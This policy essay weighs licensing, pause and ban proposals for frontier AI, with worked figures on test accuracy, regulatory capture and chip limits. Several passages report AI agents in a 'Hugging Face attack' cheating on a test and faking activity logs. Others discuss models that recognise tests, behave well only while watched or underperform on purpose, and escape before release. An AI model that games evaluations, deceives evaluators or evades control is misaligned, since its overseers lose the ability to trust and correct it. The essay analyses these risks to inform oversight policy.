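A licensing law has to define which models need a licence. Anthropic's plan starts at 10²⁵ training operations and the July FRONTIER Act at ten times that. A company can calculate this number before it begins training, so a regulator could use it to decide who needs permission to start. But the number measures computation rather than ability, and a company that discovers a more efficient method could build a dangerous model below the threshold. Hassabis would use benchmark scores, which track ability more closely. Nobody can measure those until the model exists, so they can't determine who needs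 a licence to train, and a model that deliberately scored badly might also be released without a licence.

The company then has to provide evidence, and the law has to set a standard for it. The July FRONTIER Act required verifiers to check whether a company had reduced the danger enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This writes the cost-benefit test into law, and that test can be very permissive. On Jones's figures, someone who expects AI to halve death rates could accept a one-in-four chance of extinction. A verifier who applied Russell's limit would reject the same model.

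The next choice is who decides, and what happens if they do nothing. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would have had to justify each emergency order, and a final order would have lapsed after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding of imminent danger. Under a licence, the company has to make the case, and the model waits until the authority approves it. But if applications are approved automatically when the authority hasn't answered within 30 days, the authority must again act to stop a model.

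Finally, the law has to say which activities need approval. A system built to prevent loss of control would probably need at least three approvals:

1. Before training, the company reports how much computing it will use and shows that it can secure the model and shut it down.
2. After training, but before staff or other AI systems start to rely on the model, evaluators test whether it has dangerous abilities and whether it evades control.
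3. Before release, the authority considers what millions of users, some of them malicious, could do with it.

Judging by Hashim and colleagues' descriptions, none of the three bills requires the first approval, though the SAFE AI Act's limits on the growth of abilities could restrict training in other ways. The act's tests before internal use resemble the second approval. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other groups also asked Senate leaders for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment.

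The Hugging Face attack, which began during testing, is a good reason to want the first two. Suppose half of a 10% extinction risk comes from models that escape or take over before their developers release them. Even perfect licensing of releases would then leave a 5% risk.

### How many dangerous models would pass?

No real test is perfect. Suppose that 10% of the models companies submit are dangerous, meaning that they would cause a catastrophe if people put them into wide use. Tests catch 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly fail 5% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous and 20 of those pass. Of the 900 safe models, 855 pass. The share of approved models that are dangerous is

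20 / (20 + 855) ≈ 2.3%.

Without any tests the risk would be 10%, so this licence removes more than three-quarters of it, but also refuses one safe model in 20. The licence would easily pass the cost-benefit test. The remaining risk is slightly above Aaronson's 2% limit and more than twice Bengio's 1%. Tests would have to catch about 83% of dangerous models to meet Aaronson's limit and about 91% to meet Bengio's. Both rates seem possible.

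These figures are for a single approved model, but companies release many. The table shows how the risk accumulates if each model is drawn independently from the same pool.

| Dangerous models the tests catch | Share of approved models that are dangerous | Approvals before at least one dangerous model is more likely than not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 10.5% | 7 |
| 40% | 6.6% | 11 |
| 80% | 2.3% | 30 |
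| 95% | 0.6% | about 120 |
| 99% | 0.1% | about 590 |

At a few approvals a year, tests that catch 80% of dangerous models would gain perhaps a decade. That time would be valuable mainly if researchers used it to improve the tests. A company usually builds each model on the last, so the risks aren't independent. If a method is safe, later models built with it may be safe too, and the table exaggerates the danger. But if the method has a flaw that the tests don't detect, every model that shares it may pass.

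Getting below one in a million is a different kind of task. If *m* is the share of dangerous models that the tests miss, then

0.1 × *m* / (0.1 × *m* + 0.855) < 1/1,000,000,

which means that tests must miss fewer than about one dangerous model in 117,000. Russell's limit of one in 100 million would require tests a hundred times better still, even if it covered only one model.

Confirming that a test was that good would be just as hard. To be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one dangerous model in 117,000, evaluators would have to try it on about 350,000 models known to be dangerous and see it catch every one. There aren't that many frontier models of any kind. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that OpenAI's proposed regime also still lacks most of what would make it work, including definitions of its thresholds and the bodies that would do the assessing.

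### When a model recognizes the test

Repeating the tests would improve the figures if each test's misses were unrelated to the others'. With eight such tests, each catching 80% of dangerous models, fewer than one in a million of the models that pass all eight would be dangerous. About a third of the safe models would fail at least one test, which would be expensive but bearable for a danger of this size.

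The calculation fails if the same models escape detection every time. One possible reason is that they can tell when they are being tested. The agents that attacked Hugging Face went looking for their test's answers, which they would hardly have done without treating the exercise as scored. They cheated so crudely that OpenAI noticed, but a more capable model with the same understanding could behave well until the test was over.

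Suppose only 1% of dangerous models recognize every test and behave well during it. After eight tests, about one approved model in 600 would still be dangerous, and a ninth test would not remove it. If half of dangerous models could do this, a single test that catches 80% of the others would catch only 40% of all dangerous models, and 6.6% of approved models would be dangerous. If all of them could, 10.5% of approved models would be dangerous, slightly more than with no test, because the test would fail some safe models and no dangerous ones.

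Tests for dangerous knowledge suffer less from this problem than tests of behaviour. A model that helps with a biological weapon during an evaluation has shown that it can, even if it detects the test, though one that refuses or does badly may be hiding the ability. Licensing based on tests is therefore better suited to misuse by people than to the loss of control that Hinton and Hubinger fear most. Hassabis proposes tests for signs of deception and wants models to produce reasoning that humans can read. Both would help, as long as the written reasoning reflects what the model is actually doing.

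### Proof, and review after approval

Supporters of licensing can reply that passing a test shouldn't be enough to get a licence. The 2024 *Science* paper calls for developers to make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system stays within acceptable limits. Under this rule, a company that can't explain why its model is safe gets no licence, even if the model has passed every test. Russell demands something close to a proof, which is the strictest version of the rule.

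Requiring a safety case would reduce the number of approvals, which lowers the total risk even if evaluators get no better at telling safe models from dangerous ones. A safety case could also separate the two far more sharply than a test can. To bring the risk down to one in a million, a safe model would have to be about 110,000 times as likely to be approved as a dangerous one. A valid mathematical proof might achieve that, but only for the property it proves, and that property has to be the right one. An ordinary written argument almost certainly couldn't, because human reviewers make mistakes far too often. Hubinger says Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, so for now the requirement would in effect be a ban.

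Regulators can also keep checking after approval. The July FRONTIER Act gave verifiers access to a company's records at any time, and under Amodei's plan the government could reverse a deployment as well as block one. Suppose that a dangerous model on the market has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in each three-month period, and that a review at the end of each period catches half of those that remain. The chance that a given dangerous model ever causes a catastrophe is then

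0.1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 18%.

Multiplying this by the 2.3% of approved models that are dangerous gives about 0.4% for each approved model, which is within Bengio's limit. So a fairly ordinary combination of testing and review might be good enough for some of the most worried people, at least for one model.

Review after approval works for dangers that appear while there is still time to act. If a model gives hackers too much help, there will be victims and evidence, and the authority can withdraw it. But if a model does no harm until nobody can stop it, the review will find nothing in time. Withdrawal also fails once someone has stolen the model or its developer has published it for anyone to download, because the authority can't reach those copies. Review after approval is therefore a much stronger argument for licensing if the feared event is a series of smaller disasters than if it is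 sudden extinction.

### Who writes the test?

The most common objection to licensing is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle complicated certification, while startups and open-source developers would struggle. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that critics read every safety letter from a big laboratory as an attempt to shut out competitors, but it calls this "a charge, not a proven motive".

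Shutting out competitors would be bad for customers, but it wouldn't necessarily make extinction more likely, since a regulator can watch five companies more closely than fifty. The proposals also exempt most small firms. Anthropic's applies only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending, and Hassabis would leave out startups and universities with models below the frontier. A test that the biggest companies can easily pass would be a far more dangerous result of regulatory capture.

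A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress shows how that could happen. It would have let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a judge, according to Neely's *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (2026). Companies could have paid their own evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. The draft would also have overridden some state laws.

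In June, Anthropic asked for a power to block models that posed a "significant" risk. "Imminent" is much narrower. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% within a decade may not think that any particular model is about to kill people, so a government that fully accepted the estimate might never be able to use the power. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft arguably made a dangerous release harder to prevent than under existing law, and that business interests had won. Anthropic said the bill represented the proposals it had published in June. After safety advocates protested, it promised a revision, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

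The narrow trigger alone isn't evidence of capture. The July FRONTIER Act, which Hashim considers much stronger, also required an imminent risk, with the same thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion. Under that act, federal officials could restrict a model on those grounds only through emergency orders. Neely gives Anthropic some credit for proposing a test that a court can enforce, but he warns that companies tend to set standards they can meet.

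An evaluator paid by the company whose models it tests has a reason to be lenient if it wants to be hired again, even when the fee doesn't depend on the result. A company that can choose among several evaluators will notice which ones are lenient. If this pressure halved the share of dangerous models that tests catch, from 80% to 40%, the share of approved models that are dangerous would rise from 2.3% to 6.6%.

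The usual answer is to have the government set the standards instead of the companies. ARI and its allies want this, along with compulsory, independent audits. The SAFE AI Act would do both and also use government evaluators. "No industry gets to police itself," Jacobs said in the statement announcing the outline. The July FRONTIER Act kept private verifiers but required Congress's auditors to report annually on the verifiers' independence. For the international plans, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends a compromise in which companies help write the standards alongside governments and civil society, who make them binding.

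A body independent of industry would have less money and expertise to draw on, because the companies have most of both. The writer Sebastian Mallaby, quoted in Barbara Kellerman's *AI – Who Must Lead?*, defends Hassabis's industry-funded body as the best chance of getting a well-funded, skilled safety team without waiting years for it. The SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay suggests he has a point about the wait. A single body also prevents companies from choosing a lenient evaluator, provided they can't control the people who run it. Hassabis says its board should include independent technical experts and open-source representatives, but he doesn't say who would appoint them or whether they would hold a majority.

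## Who asks for a pause or a prohibition, and on what terms?

Hinton, Bengio and Russell all supported California's SB 53. On 22 October 2025, a little over three weeks after Governor Newsom signed it, they also signed a call to prohibit superintelligence. Ammon News' *Wozniak, Branson, and Hundreds Urge Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'* names them among more than 850 early signatories. In 2026 Hinton and Russell also endorsed a Canadian campaign for a verified international ban, run by ControlAI, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from superintelligence. These scientists therefore ask for more than transparency, and have publicly sought far stricter rules worldwide than the light law they supported in California.

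Demands to stop AI vary in strictness, and they range from a single sentence to a draft treaty with fifteen articles. Bengio and Russell signed the earliest, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, in March 2023. Hinton, who still worked at Google, did not. The same nonprofit organized the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. A month later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe, published a draft treaty for the United States and China. ControlAI has a plan called *A Narrow Path* and a bill for the United Kingdom. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, proposed a slowdown, and in September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in Congress.

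| Text | What it would stop | How long, and what would end it | Enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Companies stop by choice; failing that, governments impose a moratorium |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Until scientists broadly agree it will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it | None described |
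| MIRI draft treaty, November 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research that leads towards superintelligence | Potentially decades, until researchers have a record of solving alignment problems and other safeguards exist | Chip tracking, inspections, sanctions, and force as a last resort |
| ControlAI plan and UK bill | Superintelligence, with limits on its precursors | 20 years is the aim of the plan's first phase | National laws, then international institutions |
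| AI Futures Project plan, July 2026 | No class of system; it slows the whole field | Superintelligence arrives around 2040 | A verified US–China deal and near-total disclosure |
| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | Superintelligence; for a time, also work on models above 10²⁵ operations | The ban is permanent; the pause ends when a new federal department has staff and rules | Up to 20 years in prison |

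### What a signature proves

The 2023 signatories wanted every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, quotes the letter's call for governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the companies wouldn't stop. The pause would not have applied to products already on the market or to AI research in general, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

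In interviews and questionnaires, 37 of the signatories explained why they had signed the letter. Many neither expected a pause nor advocated one, and many weren't mainly worried about existential risk. They shared the view that companies were developing AI too fast. Some hoped to give cautious developers an excuse to slow down, and others wanted to get regulators to act faster or to alert the public. A group of 37 can't show how common these motives were among the many thousands who signed, but it does show that signing a letter is weak evidence of wanting what it requests.

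The same caution applies to the 2025 statement. Its early signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). They would probably disagree about who should enforce a ban. The Decoder reported that Russell himself denied the group was calling for a ban in the usual sense.

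The evidence for the three scientists goes beyond one signature. Hinton and Russell backed a prohibition again in 2026, in a text that specifies an international "trust but verify" regime. Bengio's ideal of a perfectly coordinated world would also rule out risky AGI experiments. Whatever doubt the interviews cast on whether people who sign a call for a ban want one applies equally to SB 53, because endorsing a disclosure law doesn't prove that someone wants only disclosure.

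### Who decides that it is safe?

The 2025 signatories call for a prohibition "not lifted before" both conditions are met. These are minimum conditions, so meeting them wouldn't oblige anyone to lift the ban. The statement doesn't specify who would judge whether they have been met, or how much risk is acceptable. Bengio won't accept a 1% chance of catastrophe, Aaronson would accept 2%, and Russell wants a chance of at most one in 100 million a year. All three could sincerely support the statement and still disagree for decades about whether to lift the ban.

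MIRI's draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests more specific conditions for building superintelligence. Alignment researchers would need a multi-year record of solving the problems they set out to solve, and would have to agree that their methods work on superintelligence. The world would also need strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build it. Critics in a discussion under *New report* complained that this still isn't an exit plan. A defender replied that the treaty's governing body could judge safety cases as researchers produced them, and that anything more specific would be make-believe.

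The voting rule seems to me the larger difficulty with that reply, though it isn't one the critics raised.

 

According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), fundamental changes to the treaty need the consensus of its Executive Council, whose members at first are the United States and China. Either government could therefore keep the ban in force by refusing to amend it, and either could withdraw from the treaty by giving 12 months' notice.

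### Defining the banned system

A workable ban on superintelligence has to stop something earlier and easier to measure than superintelligence itself. The 2025 statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", but an inspector can't use that definition, because a system has to exist before anyone can test it. Article I of the treaty text in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* deals with this by also forbidding activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence, on the ground that nobody knows when further progress would produce it.

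An early summary of the Sanders–Casar bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed to ban systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would have covered human-level AI. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill as introduced covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The bill's scope depends greatly on whether "human" means an average person or the best expert in each field.

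The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The OpenAI agents that faked their activity logs during the Hugging Face attack were arguably deceiving humans, so a strict regulator might conclude that the ban covers some existing models. Casar says the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems, and a lenient regulator might reserve "deceive" for something much worse. The ban's strictness would depend heavily on how future regulators interpret these traits.

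The bill's temporary pause has a much clearer boundary. It covers systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, a threshold that about 30 models had crossed by 2025. When the pause ends depends on staffing and rules, so Congress could prolong it by underfunding the new department, or a president could end it quickly with weak rules. After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it. This licensing system includes something like the approval before training that the three rival bills seem to lack.

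Under Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence, individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", according to his Senate office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The office compares the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill's endorsers include a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

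### Counting chips

Most plans for a ban rely on hardware. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips. Nvidia designs most of these chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Inspectors can monitor a supply chain with so few companies much more easily than software.

MIRI's draft sets two main limits. Companies would need approval and monitoring for training above 10²² operations and could not train above 10²⁴ at all. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored site. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically uses perhaps half of that. Sixteen of them together manage

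16 × 0.5 × 10¹⁵ = 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

At that rate, a hidden cluster just within the limit would take two weeks to reach 10²² operations and about four years to reach 10²⁴. Cheating on a useful scale would take many more chips, which are harder to hide.

The limits work only if algorithms stand still. MIRI cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continued for ten years, a model that now takes 10²⁶ operations would need only

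10²⁶ / 3¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 × 10²¹ operations,

which is below MIRI's monitoring limit. The 16 chips could do it in under three days. An essay in Persuasion argues from the same trend that monitoring could become impossible within a few years, and that even terrorists might eventually be able to build superintelligence.

MIRI also wants to restrict research that would defeat the chip limits. The treaty would forbid or control work on much more efficient training, better AI chips, and methods of spreading training across many sites. MIRI admits that restricting research is normally a bad idea. It hopes to verify the rule by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers, which is feasible partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also notes that such experts are now rare, but predicts that AI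 will automate much of their work. If AI agents do the research, inspectors will have to examine what the chips are running instead of interviewing scientists, and the research rule will then depend on the hardware controls it was meant to protect.

### Inspectors, and countries that refuse

Under MIRI's treaty, inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve a large training run on site. A joint technical body could examine the code and data under supervision and pause the run if it found something alarming. Either country could request a short-notice inspection of a suspicious facility. But the Executive Council must approve such inspections unanimously, and if that rule extends to a member's own sites, the suspected country could block the visit. The treaty lets both governments keep using their own spies, which would matter a great deal if an inspection were blocked.

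Other countries might refuse to join. MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Under the treaty, members would first restrict chip exports to countries that refused, then add sanctions and visa bans. If those measures failed, members could launch narrow cyber or military attacks on a facility that was developing superintelligence. The stated rationale is that frightened states might do this anyway, so the treaty would regulate it. This is the hardest part of the treaty to defend, because attacking a nuclear-armed country's data centre could start the kind of war the treaty is supposed to avoid.

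*Keep the Future Human* would use lighter pressure. The US government would ask companies to stop training above 10²⁷ operations, a limit a thousand times looser than MIRI's, and tell other countries that it might lift the pause if they didn't take similar steps. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* would ban superintelligence in Britain as a first step towards an international agreement. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026 as a private member's bill, a kind that rarely becomes law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government won't support the bill but is exploring narrower measures.

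MIRI doesn't expect governments to adopt its treaty all at once either. In the first stage it describes, the United States and China promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, begin tracking chips at home, and share limited information. Limits on training come later. Since MIRI would start with fairly mild measures even though its treaty is the strictest here, a scientist who supports a transparency rule today may well have the same ultimate goal.

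### A slowdown to 2040

The AI Futures Project would let companies keep building more capable models, but slowly. The group wants the United States and China to agree on a "verified slowdown", in which several companies in several countries approach superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so", as one member told Axios in *First look*. Companies would disclose "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders could check their safety work. In 2026, more than a thousand AI insiders also asked Washington for a way to slow down.

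A pause with a fixed end date is easier to negotiate than one that lasts until scientists reach a consensus, but nobody knows whether safety research will be finished by that date. By the break-even calculation for people now alive, a ten-year delay has to cut the extinction risk by about seven percentage points, for example from 10% to 3%. The 20-year delay ControlAI proposes would have to cut it by about 14 points, which is impossible if the risk is only 10%. MIRI instead applies the tolerable-risk test, arguing that a 10% risk is enough to justify a halt that could last decades because society doesn't tolerate anything close to that risk from nuclear power.

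### Now, or at a danger sign?

A conditional pause might begin, for example, when a model can complete 80% of the steps needed to copy itself and survive on other computers, with 80% reliability. Like Bostrom, supporters expect safety researchers to make better use of a later pause. By then the public would also have seen the danger and might support a longer halt. The rule is also easier to pass because nobody has to give up anything they are already doing.

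An immediate ban is simpler to explain and harder to manipulate than one that takes effect only when tests find dangerous abilities. MIRI adds that nobody can reliably predict when those abilities will appear, so the later ban might come too late. Once a dangerous model exists, a government has to control every computer that can run it as well as those that can train the next one. A model that recognizes its tests might also never trigger the ban.

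Supporters of a conditional pause can answer most of this by choosing a very sensitive condition, but such a condition may already have been met. If the condition had been that agents break out of their test environment and attack another company, the pause would have begun in the summer of 2026. With a condition that sensitive, the two positions recommend the same thing, and much of the remaining disagreement is about which incidents should trigger a pause.

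Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised to stop or delay development under certain conditions, but, as Bernie Sanders's Senate office points out, each company would decide for itself whether those conditions had been met. In early 2026 Hassabis said he would support a pause if other companies and countries paused too, and Amodei was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. Amodei therefore combines his 25% estimate with a willingness to slow down, but not to go first. If every leading developer took that position, no slowdown would begin. Keep the Future Human also makes its proposed American pause depend on others, but the pause would come first and end if they refused to join.

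### Four objections to a ban

Bostrom warns that a stockpile of unused computing power could make AI advance suddenly when a pause ends. MIRI's draft would slow improvements in algorithms and chips by limiting research, but it lets factories keep making chips under supervision, so the stockpile could still grow. If the ban ends by agreement, regulators could prevent a sudden jump by raising the training limits gradually. But if it collapses because a country withdraws or cheats, the stockpile would make the next race faster than the one the ban interrupted.

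A ban might also hand the lead to secret projects, which would probably be less careful than today's companies. Suppose the extinction risk without a ban is 10%, and a secret project would carry a 50% risk. If *f* is the chance that such a project succeeds despite the ban, the ban reduces the total risk when

*f* × 50% < 10%,

that is, when *f* is below 20%. To get the risk down to Bengio's 1%, *f* would have to be below 2%. Supporters can reasonably hope for the first figure while large training runs still need thousands of traceable chips. The second would require extraordinarily good inspection. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* regards the dependence on chips as a real source of leverage, but its author is still fairly pessimistic about regulation, even within one country.

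A ban would also give officials the power to track researchers, supervise data centres and decide which ideas scientists may publish. MIRI concedes that governments could abuse this power, but argues that the present course is worse, because as few as one to ten people could control an aligned superintelligence and might rule without any check. This is a good reply to someone who wants no regulation, but it is less convincing against licensing, which could also keep superintelligence out of private hands and might need less surveillance. The danger of abuse also grows if research continues, since governments would eventually have to monitor home computers to keep the ban working. MIRI calls that morally undesirable and doubts it is possible.

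The last objection is that the world would lose whatever good a better AI would have done. Under MIRI's treaty, people could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialized systems for medical diagnosis, industry or self-driving cars. The loss would be in new general-purpose models. DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released for anyone to download in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times MIRI's limit. Nobody could legally train another model on that scale without a special exemption.

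## What do worried employees of AI companies ask for?

MIRI and ControlAI want governments to ban superintelligence. Many of the people trying to build it are also afraid of it, but when large numbers of them spoke out together in 2026, they asked only for the means to slow AI development later if that became necessary.

### Anthropic's offer to pause

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (4 June 2026) that the company's own model, Claude, now writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic puts into production. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. Claude averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025 and a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. Favaro and Clark think AI systems may eventually design their own successors, and that today's rare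 cases of misbehaviour might then become more common with each generation until people lost control.

They wanted the world to be able to slow or pause frontier development so that society and safety research could catch up. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if the other developers near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. They thought a company that stopped alone would achieve "much less" because a rival would take the lead.

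An agreement among rivals would trigger this conditional pause, but no danger sign would be enough to. Favaro and Clark wrote that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides, but didn't propose answers. They also pointed out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that earlier arms treaties took decades to prepare, adding, "We don't have that long."

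Anthropic had become less willing to hold back alone. In February it abandoned a unilateral commitment in its safety policy, according to TNW's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. The Philadelphia Inquirer's June article *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* reports that OpenAI had taken a different position from Anthropic's the day before, arguing that democratic governments must set the rules and that no single company should decide the pace of AI.

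### The July statement

On 28 July, employees of several companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." They didn't ask any company to slow down now, and they didn't describe the tools or say when anyone should use them.

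By that evening 1,134 people had signed, 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Of the signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. They included Amodei, Leike, Hubinger, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The total had reached 1,324 by early August, according to Willison's blog.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, but most of their employees hadn't signed it, at least on the first day. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a rough estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that 9.8% of employees had signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, including DeepMind. Some of the others may not have heard about it yet, so these figures don't show how many disagreed.

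Seventy of the first signatories added public comments, and they want very different things. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't think the current pace is dangerous yet but wants the option to slow down. Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, called pacing "heavy-handed and potentially extreme" and said the world may never need it. Dylan Moore of OpenAI thinks the United States should avoid slowing down while its competitors advance.

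Others want action soon. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI would start with more transparency about how companies train models and use them internally. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wants binding regulation now. David Clyde, who works on training at OpenAI, fears every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world may urgently want a coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development".

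Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signatories and told Fortune that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). He is clearly wrong about some of them but may be right about most, since only about 6% left a comment and people with strong views are more likely to leave one. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, guessed that many signed out of "a general sense of uneasiness" with several causes.

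A signature on the July statement is therefore good evidence that someone supports its near-term demand, but almost no evidence of which policy they prefer. Song and Carroll both signed it, though she thinks pacing may never be necessary and he can imagine a ban.

### A bridge with disputed odds

Nate Soares of MIRI went through the statement clause by clause and called it "decent by the standards of 2024". He objected to its opening, where the signatories wrote that AI could create a dramatically better future but that this future "is not guaranteed". He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilization is 2% to 20% or above 90%, and that a bridge would be closed at once if engineers disagreed about it like that.

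The bridge comparison holds even if the most optimistic experts are right, because no authority would let traffic onto a bridge with a 2% chance of collapse. It fits AI less well in another respect, since one official can close a bridge and drivers can take another route, but nobody has authority over every AI company in the world. The signatories were asking for tools that would make the equivalent of a closure possible. Still, engineers who wanted the power to close a bridge would normally begin by warning that it might collapse.

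Soares also complained about the phrase "address emerging risks", which a politician might take to mean the recent hacks, while the signatories might mean AI systems that crowd humanity out. He would have written that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control."

Mowshowitz prefers that wording too, and he agrees that the phrase about emerging risks is deliberately ambiguous. He supports the published text anyway because "stop" would have lost it many signatures. Judging by the comments from Song and Moore, he is probably right. But a legislator who read the July statement would learn only that more than a thousand insiders were worried, not that some of them thought everyone might die. The 2024 letter from Hinton, Bengio and Russell about SB 1047 had the same drawback.

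### A resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had also signed in July, stated that fear explicitly when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. He wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives* quotes his explanation of why they continue. He wrote that many people at OpenAI haven't "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said those at Anthropic have, but they believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they feel they must get there first.

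Hubinger publicly agreed and gave his own estimate of over 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI systems, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He added that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

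More senior people had given much the same warning as Coxon at least four times since 2023, but Coxon's post reached more people, according to Fortune (2026). It had over 150 million views within two days. Members of Congress called for new rules, and the speaker of New York's City Council invited Coxon to testify at an October hearing on a package of AI bills (The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026)).

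### Did Coxon propose anything?

Critics most often complained that Coxon gave people nothing to act on. In a Fortune commentary, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) objected that Coxon offered no proof, named no dangerous project and suggested no legislation. She quoted the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting" and feared that the panic would lead to "terrible policy". Another journalist, Ian Krietzberg, pointed out that Coxon hadn't revealed any secret wrongdoing.

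Coxon may have had nothing to reveal. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected it to, because companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners". He objects that the race itself is reckless, and Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence is better evidence for that than a leaked email would be.

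Coxon proposed no legislation, as Forlini says, but he did name a policy. He wrote that the Hugging Face attack had made pacing agreements between American companies more realistic. He also thought preventing a global race might take "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Such a ban is far stricter than the July statement. He didn't say how long the ban would last, who would enforce it or what would end it, so a legislator couldn't have turned it into a bill.

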